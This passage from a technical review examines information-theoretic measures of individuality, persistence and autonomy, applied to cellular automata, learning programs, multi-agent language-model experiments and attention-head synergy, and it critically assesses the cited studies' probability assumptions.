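The theorem holds for every starting square, including one that contains only 0s. A square of empty cells on an empty grid therefore also splits into four individuals, even though nothing on the grid ever changes. The count depends on what the rule would do to other contents, not on whether the square contains anything. Doubrovinski proves a related result, that the parity rule has no preferred individuals. He tests whether a window transmits its own changes without letting in changes from the cells around it. Under this rule the answer depends only on the window's shape and the time that has passed, so an organism-like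 pattern and an arbitrary patch of the same shape get the same result.

### What the definition still assumes

The definition uses one history and one actual environment, but it still averages over possible contents. Requiring a condition to hold for at least three quarters of them is the same as requiring it to hold with probability at least 0.75 when every content is equally likely. Doubrovinski acknowledges the connection. Up to constants, his tests match a Shannon quantity, Ay and Polani's information flow, for a uniform intervention with the background held fixed. One can therefore use counts of how many replacements lead to the same later content instead of the Kolmogorov complexities in these tests.

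The uniform distribution causes the same difficulties as before, because a test on a snail would mostly examine things that aren't snails. Doubrovinski runs into a similar problem with membranes. If a window includes the cells of a membrane, a random replacement almost always breaks the membrane open. He thinks the theory needs a rule under which membranes repair themselves, but leaves constructing one as an open problem.

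The count also depends on which parts of the system someone could set independently, and the theory takes these as given. Relabelling the cells or their states by a computable rule shifts the thresholds by at most a constant. This bound may not hold for descriptions that merge several cells into one. Biologists also have no standard list of cells and states for an ant colony.

Holding the environment fixed also affects the result, because it treats the environment as known. Suppose there are a million copies of the XOR machine, and the second coins take their faces from a long tape that never changes. Anyone who has the tape can recover the original faces of the first coins from their later ones. The first coins therefore transmit at a low k, whether the tape contains only 0s or looks like fair coin tosses. A* for each machine is one bit with the tape of 0s and zero with the random-looking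 tape, while A is one bit with both. Transmission thus behaves like colonial individuality here. It shows that the original faces can be recovered with the tape, but not whether they can be recovered from the first coins alone.

All the theorems concern deterministic automata with a known rule. A researcher with one record of an ant colony would have to infer the rule, including its output for states the colony never enters, before applying any of the definitions.

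### The comparison with other theories

Doubrovinski lists seven conditions that a definition of individuality should meet and compares five approaches. The two not yet covered in this report are integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that also assigns borders to systems, and the autopoietic approach, which looks for patterns that maintain themselves. He calls his entries for the other approaches provisional and based on his own reading.

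| Condition | Lineages | Krakauer and colleagues | Ay and Polani | Integrated information | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells exact copies apart | yes | not determined | yes | yes | not determined |
| Allows complete turnover of content | yes | no | not applicable | no | yes |
| Represents splits and mergers | yes | no | not applicable | no | not determined |
| Gives the same result under recoding | yes, up to constants | partly | partly | partly | not determined |
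| Uses both information and interventions | yes | no | yes | yes | not determined |
| Applies to a single run | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Finds regions without prescribing them | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |

His own approach meets every condition, which is less impressive because he designed it to. The entries for a single run also look inconsistent. He gives Ay and Polani only "partly" because their measure averages over interventions, but his own tests of transmission and separation count over all interventions, and he proves that the two are equivalent up to constants. By the same standard, his approach should also get "partly", since only continuity concerns a single history. The "no" for Krakauer and colleagues on turnover is debatable too, because a variable such as the number of workers in a colony can stay the same while every worker is replaced.

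According to a declaration in the preprint, Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text, while Doubrovinski supplied several of the main ideas and directed the revisions. The core of the parity theorem is short enough to check by hand, and the other proofs are also worth checking, given the misstated limit on chains.

### Copies and self-made offspring

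A genealogy of individuals shows which ones descend from which, but not whether the parent or the rule made the offspring. The parity rule, for example, copies any pattern. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proposes a test based on von Neumann's machine, which carries a description of itself. The machine builds another machine from the description, then gives the new machine a copy of the description.

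A self-reproducer in this sense multiplies and has two parts, a code and a machine. Its offspring inherit changes to the code but not changes to the machine, because each offspring's machine is built from the code, much as a child can inherit a mutation but not a scar. The code must also contain enough information to specify the machine, and removing the machine must stop the copying.

Doubrovinski proves that this definition excludes rules that copy every pattern, and also an "infection" rule under which a cell becomes 1 whenever a neighbour is 1. He also proves, in an abstract model, that the observed run alone isn't enough to tell whether a machine was built from its description or copied directly by something else. He has not yet proved that von Neumann's own machine meets the definition, but he has reduced the question to explicit hypotheses.

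## Which probability model suits an AI system that learns?

An engineer can save a trained AI system, make a thousand copies and start them all from the same state. She can then record alternative histories of the system, whereas a biologist can only imagine those of an ant colony, which lives once. The engineer still has to decide what should differ between runs, and the results can depend heavily on that choice.

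### Reruns as a real ensemble

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) specifies tests of this kind for artificial agents that send messages. The agents' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during 10,000 test episodes. One test uses frequencies across these episodes to estimate how much an agent's message depends on its context once the agent's state is known. The agent passes if the estimate is below 0.01 bits. In another test, the experimenter replaces an agent's state and nothing else, then checks whether its most common message changes. Bourrat pointed out that ideal interventions never occur in the real world, but experimenters can perform them almost routinely on a copied program.

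Language models have a further advantage because researchers don't have to estimate their probabilities by counting. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. To estimate the entropy of a model's replies to one prompt, a researcher can sample some replies, multiply the token probabilities to get each reply's probability, and average −log₂ of the results. This estimate is unbiased even when the sample is small. By contrast, a plug-in estimate from 1,000 replies can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however varied the model's writing is.

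These probabilities describe how a program samples its tokens, so they resemble physical chances more than anyone's beliefs. But they apply only to someone who doesn't know the seed of the program's random number generator. An exact rerun with the same prompt and seed gives the same reply, so every entropy is zero.

Mutual information also depends on a distribution over prompts, which the model doesn't supply. Suppose a tester tells a model a code word, asks for it ten minutes later in the same conversation, and always gets the right answer. The mutual information between the word and the answer is ten bits if she draws the word from a list of 1,024 equally likely words, but zero if she uses the same word in every test.

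In a laboratory, the tester can at least state which distribution she used. Once the system is in use, she can copy the model but not its customers, the websites it reads or the other programs it interacts with. So she knows the system's mechanism φ very well but almost nothing about the environment's mechanism ψ.

### A learner that counts

The simplest learning system is a program that watches a coin and counts heads. Suppose the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After n tosses, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so the entropy of the count is log₂(n + 1) bits. Someone who knows the bias can predict the count better. Their remaining uncertainty, averaged over all biases, is about ½ log₂ n + 0.60 bits. The difference is the information that the count carries about the bias:

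I(count;bias) ≈ ½ log₂ n − 0.60 bits.

The formula is too low for very short series, so the table gives exact values.

| Tosses | Information about the bias, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 4.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.36 |

The factor of one half arises because the error in an estimated bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses. Quadrupling the number of tosses halves the error, which adds one bit of information about the bias. An observer who already knows the bias learns nothing more about it from the count, no matter how many tosses the learner has counted.

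Predictive information, the information between a process's past and its future, grows at the same rate. Bialek and colleagues show that each unknown parameter contributes about ½ log₂ N bits after N observations. The two results agree because past tosses help predict later ones only through what they reveal about the bias, and the count contains all of that information. The learner's 4.38 bits are therefore also its information about the coin's entire future.

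Bialek and colleagues define a learning curve as the amount each new observation adds to this information. After 1,000 tosses, the next one adds only about 0.0007 bits. A learner can therefore have a high score when it has almost stopped learning, and would keep that score if someone switched its learning off.

Their three kinds of growth appear in a simulation of chains of a billion spins, which are two-state variables that influence one another. When only neighbours interacted, with a fixed strength, the predictive information stayed finite because a longer stretch of the chain added no information about the rest. It grew logarithmically when they drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins, and as a power law when distant spins also interacted and there were many strengths to learn.

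An engineer can rerun the counting program in several ways. The next table gives A*, which here is the information that the count after 1,000 tosses provides about the count one toss later.

| What differs between reruns | A* | Part of A* that concerns the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the same tosses every time | 0 | 0 |
| The tosses, always of a fair coin | 5.03 | 0 |
| The tosses and the coin, with a bias of 0.4 or 0.6 | 6.03 | 1.00 |
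| The tosses and the coin, with any bias equally likely | 9.25 | 4.38 |

The program is identical in every row. The 5.03 bits in the second row record how many of the first 1,000 tosses landed heads. These bits persist from one step to the next, but they don't help predict a coin already known to be fair. A* counts all information that persists, so a high A* doesn't necessarily mean that a system has learned anything about the world.

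In the discussion of non-ergodic processes, the coin of unknown bias needed an imaginary lottery to choose its bias. For an AI system there is often a real lottery, namely the program that generates its training or test tasks. This gives the ensemble a factual basis, but only for questions about those tasks. One could also use the learner's own assumptions about the coin as the standard, but a programmer chose those assumptions too.

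### Three timescales

An AI system can carry information forward in the text it is working on, in notes it stores between sessions, and in its weights, the main parameters of a neural network.

| Timescale | The system's state S | What can stay fixed | What usually changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one context | Activations produced by the text so far | The weights and the way of choosing tokens | The distribution over states, as the text grows |
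| Across sessions | Stored notes | The weights and the rule for updating notes | The amount stored, the users and the tasks |
| Across weight updates | The weights | The training method and the source of data | The system's behaviour on both shorter timescales |

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) describes the shortest timescale for current language models. The state is the key-value cache, the set of activations after the model has processed some tokens. The model reaches its next state by generating a token and processing it. With fixed weights, the rule for this step is the same at every token. But the process isn't stationary, because the cache grows with each token and so doesn't return to an earlier state. Comparing reruns at the same position in the text, as with repeated trials, avoids this problem.

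Using the whole cache as S also makes A* uninformative. As long as the model drops nothing from the cache, the next state contains the present one, so I(S′;S) equals H(S), the entropy of the text so far. A model that wrote random tokens would therefore score higher than one that wrote coherent text. A researcher can avoid this by choosing a narrower state, such as the model's current plan, but then has to justify the choice.

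The distribution of users matters more on the second timescale. Suppose an assistant stores eight yes-or-no preferences for each user, and after a few sessions its notes are correct and no longer change. A* is eight bits when computed across a population of users whose preferences are independent and evenly split, but zero when computed across reruns with the same user, as with the code word.

A store of notes that keeps growing is not stationary. A store with a size limit can become stationary if old notes disappear as fast as new ones arrive and the statistics of the users and tasks stay the same. For example, if the counting program kept only the latest 100 tosses, it would hold 2.74 bits of information about the coin's bias no matter how long it ran.

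A weight update changes φ, so an earlier measurement describes a system that no longer runs. If researchers treat the weights as S, the natural ensemble is a set of complete training runs with different random starting weights and data orders. This is practical for a small network but takes a great deal of compute for a large one. If researchers have only one training run, they can use the methods for drifting systems to follow gradual updates, but not the sudden replacement of one model by another.

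Crutchfield and Jurgens prove that the information signals of an observing agent are stationary under certain conditions, such as when the environment is stationary and the agent reads it through a fixed-length window. Because their agent's internal model is fixed, the result can apply to an AI system within a context but not across weight updates.

### Groups of language-model agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low, and didn't know how many others were guessing. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target.

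One of Riedl's measures is

I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xₖ;V′),

where V is the group's present error, V′ is its error in the next round, and Xₖ is agent k's departure from an equal share of the target. Riedl sorted these quantities into two levels, low and high. The first term has the form of A*, with the group's error as the system. The sum subtracts what each agent's guess predicts by itself. If all ten agents provide the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times, so a closely aligned group can have a negative score.

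Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second also gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. About 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this measure, which is no more than chance would produce. But a test that combined all the groups was highly significant, and after corrections for bias the typical score was above zero under every prompt. These results are evidence of a tendency across many groups, but they can't establish that any particular group is integrated.

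The prompts made a clearer difference to another quantity, the information that three agents' guesses together provide about the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero with the first two prompts (p = 0.97 and 0.85) and positive with the third (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). The weights were the same throughout, so this kind of integration is a property of the model and its instructions together. The three prompts had similar success rates, so greater integration didn't lead directly to more success.

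The 600 groups form a real ensemble, but Riedl used them mainly to test whether typical scores were above zero. Riedl estimated the probabilities within each score from successive rounds of one game, although the agents were adjusting their guesses throughout. Riedl also removed time trends and compared the scores with shuffled data, which reduces the problem. Estimating the probabilities separately for each round, by pooling the 200 groups, would avoid it more directly, at least in the early rounds, before successful groups drop out.

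Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three gave broadly similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop the swings. All the experiments used the same guessing game, and Riedl says more work is needed to show whether the findings extend to other tasks.

### Integration inside a model

Other researchers have looked for integration among a single model's components. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied attention heads, which combine information from different places in a text. They gave several open models prompts from six categories of task, ranging from grammar to emotional intelligence, and recorded the size of every head's output at each token of a 100-token reply. They then calculated the persistent synergy and redundancy of each pair of heads, averaged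 over tokens and prompts.

Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the first and last layers. The same pattern appeared among the experts in one model, which are alternative modules within a layer. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the components reduced accuracy on a mathematics test more than adding it to redundant or randomly chosen ones. The measure therefore identifies components that matter to performance, at least on that test.

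Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also examined versions of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, saved at different stages of training. The pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, which is direct evidence that weight updates can change the results of such a measurement. However, the comparison ranks the heads within each version of the model, so it shows where synergy was concentrated at each stage but not whether the total amount rose or fell.

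The ensemble here is the tokens in replies to a chosen list of prompts. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the measure of redundancy. They recommend justifying these choices theoretically and checking alternatives. Researchers should treat the list of prompts the same way, because a list of only grammar exercises might produce a different ranking.

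### Agents and their surroundings

Neither study measured how an agent and its environment share control, which is closer to what A*, A and nC are meant to capture. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a score for the whole loop of state, action and next state:

P = I(S,action;S′) / [H(S) + H(action) + H(S′)].

P can't exceed one half for ordinary, non-quantum systems. The researchers calculated it over sliding windows for 21 trained policies with frozen weights that controlled a simulated running robot, and found a value of about 0.33. A double pendulum, which takes no actions, scored about 0.48. The researchers interpret the policies' lower value as a tradeoff for being able to act.

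A score of 0.33 can't establish that by itself. Suppose the state, the action and the next state are three copies of one fair coin toss. The numerator is one bit and the denominator is three bits, so P is 0.33 even though the state completely determines the action.

Hafez and colleagues therefore also require choice, meaning that H(action|S) is above zero, and a "predictive asymmetry", H(S′|S,action) − H(S,action|S′). This asymmetry always equals H(S′) − H(S,action). In a stationary record, S and S′ have the same entropy, so the asymmetry reduces to −H(action|S), the negative of the quantity used in the choice condition. The pendulum's asymmetry of about zero follows from the same identity and is not evidence of anything particular to its physics.

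The evidence is stronger for using the score as an alarm. When the researchers disturbed the robot or its surroundings, a monitor based on P and related quantities detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, compared with 44 per cent for a monitor based on the robot's reward. They left out policies whose scores were unstable before the disturbance, because the method needs a stationary baseline. The detection rate therefore doesn't apply to systems that were already drifting, as a learning system would be.

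P was also calculated from token frequencies in 4,574 turns of conversation between Llama 3.1 8B and three other language models. It correlated with a measure of textual similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with another model's ratings of quality in only 15. P seems to reflect the form of a conversation more than its content.

Research on continual learning, in which a system never stops learning, has produced a measure that separates the two directions of influence. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment as the information that flows from its actions to its observations. The basic quantity is directed information,

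I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁,…,Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁,…,Yᵢ₋₁).

If only the latest step matters, each term of plasticity has the form of nC, with the actions as the system and the observations as the environment. A system that responds readily to what it observes therefore has high plasticity and high environmental determination. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, and suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both.

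Plasticity also depends on a chosen set of environments, because its full definition takes the highest value over that set. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) restricts the set to environments that lead to meaningful continual learning. The restriction is sensible, but someone has to decide which environments qualify.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, calculated plasticity in small artificial worlds. In one with two states and two actions, their method reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, close to the maximum of one bit, and zero empowerment. The policy with the highest plasticity was a fixed rule that takes a different action in each state and never learns. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room where it controlled its movements or one where every move took it to a random place. It went to the random room because unpredictable observations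 gave it more to respond to. High plasticity in this sense shows that a system is responsive, but not that it learns. Lucas and Precup leave methods for large neural networks to future work.

### What would a score show about autonomy?

Suppose an AI agent pursues a goal that training has fixed in its weights, such as winning at chess. Every copy has the same goal, so it doesn't vary between reruns and contributes nothing to A*. The agent's moves depend closely on its opponent's, which can make nC high. By these measures, the agent might look like a system that its environment controls, even if it wins every game.

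A low A* is therefore no evidence that a system lacks lasting goals of its own. To detect such goals, researchers would have to include models with different goals in the ensemble, or alter the weights and see what changes. A high A* is also ambiguous, since it could come from a record of old coin tosses or a cache full of random text. In both cases, A* is much more informative about how much varying information the system retains than about whether it acts independently of its users.

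Some proposed measures of autonomy exist only as definitions. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes an agent's autonomy with four numbers, including how far it forms beliefs independently of its human supervisors, but defines all of them relative to an assumed causal model. Integrated information has required too much computation to calculate exactly for large systems because, as *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) explains, the computation grows exponentially with the number of units. The paper's formulas also use a baseline that averages over every possible starting state, which again assumes a uniform distribution.

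Simpler measures are easy to calculate but can miss persistence altogether. *Interaction Theater* (2026) pools all the comments a language-model agent wrote under different posts and calculates the entropy of its vocabulary. Reordering the comments would not change the value, so it can't show whether the agent carried anything from one comment to the next.

None of these studies reports A*, A and nC for a language-model agent and its surroundings, and none follows information in an agent's stored notes from session to session. The Pythia comparison covers weight updates but gives ranks but no values in bits. Riedl, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, and Hafez and colleagues measured language models from 2025 or earlier, so their results may not hold for newer ones.

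We have little reason to expect a score to stay the same when the tasks change. In Riedl's experiment, a new instruction changed one score from about zero to clearly positive. A model's transition probabilities are more stable, because a model with fixed weights and sampling settings gives the same probabilities for the same input, whatever tasks it normally receives. A researcher who saves the model can therefore recalculate a score for a new distribution of tasks. After a weight update, she has to measure the transition probabilities again, because they may have changed.
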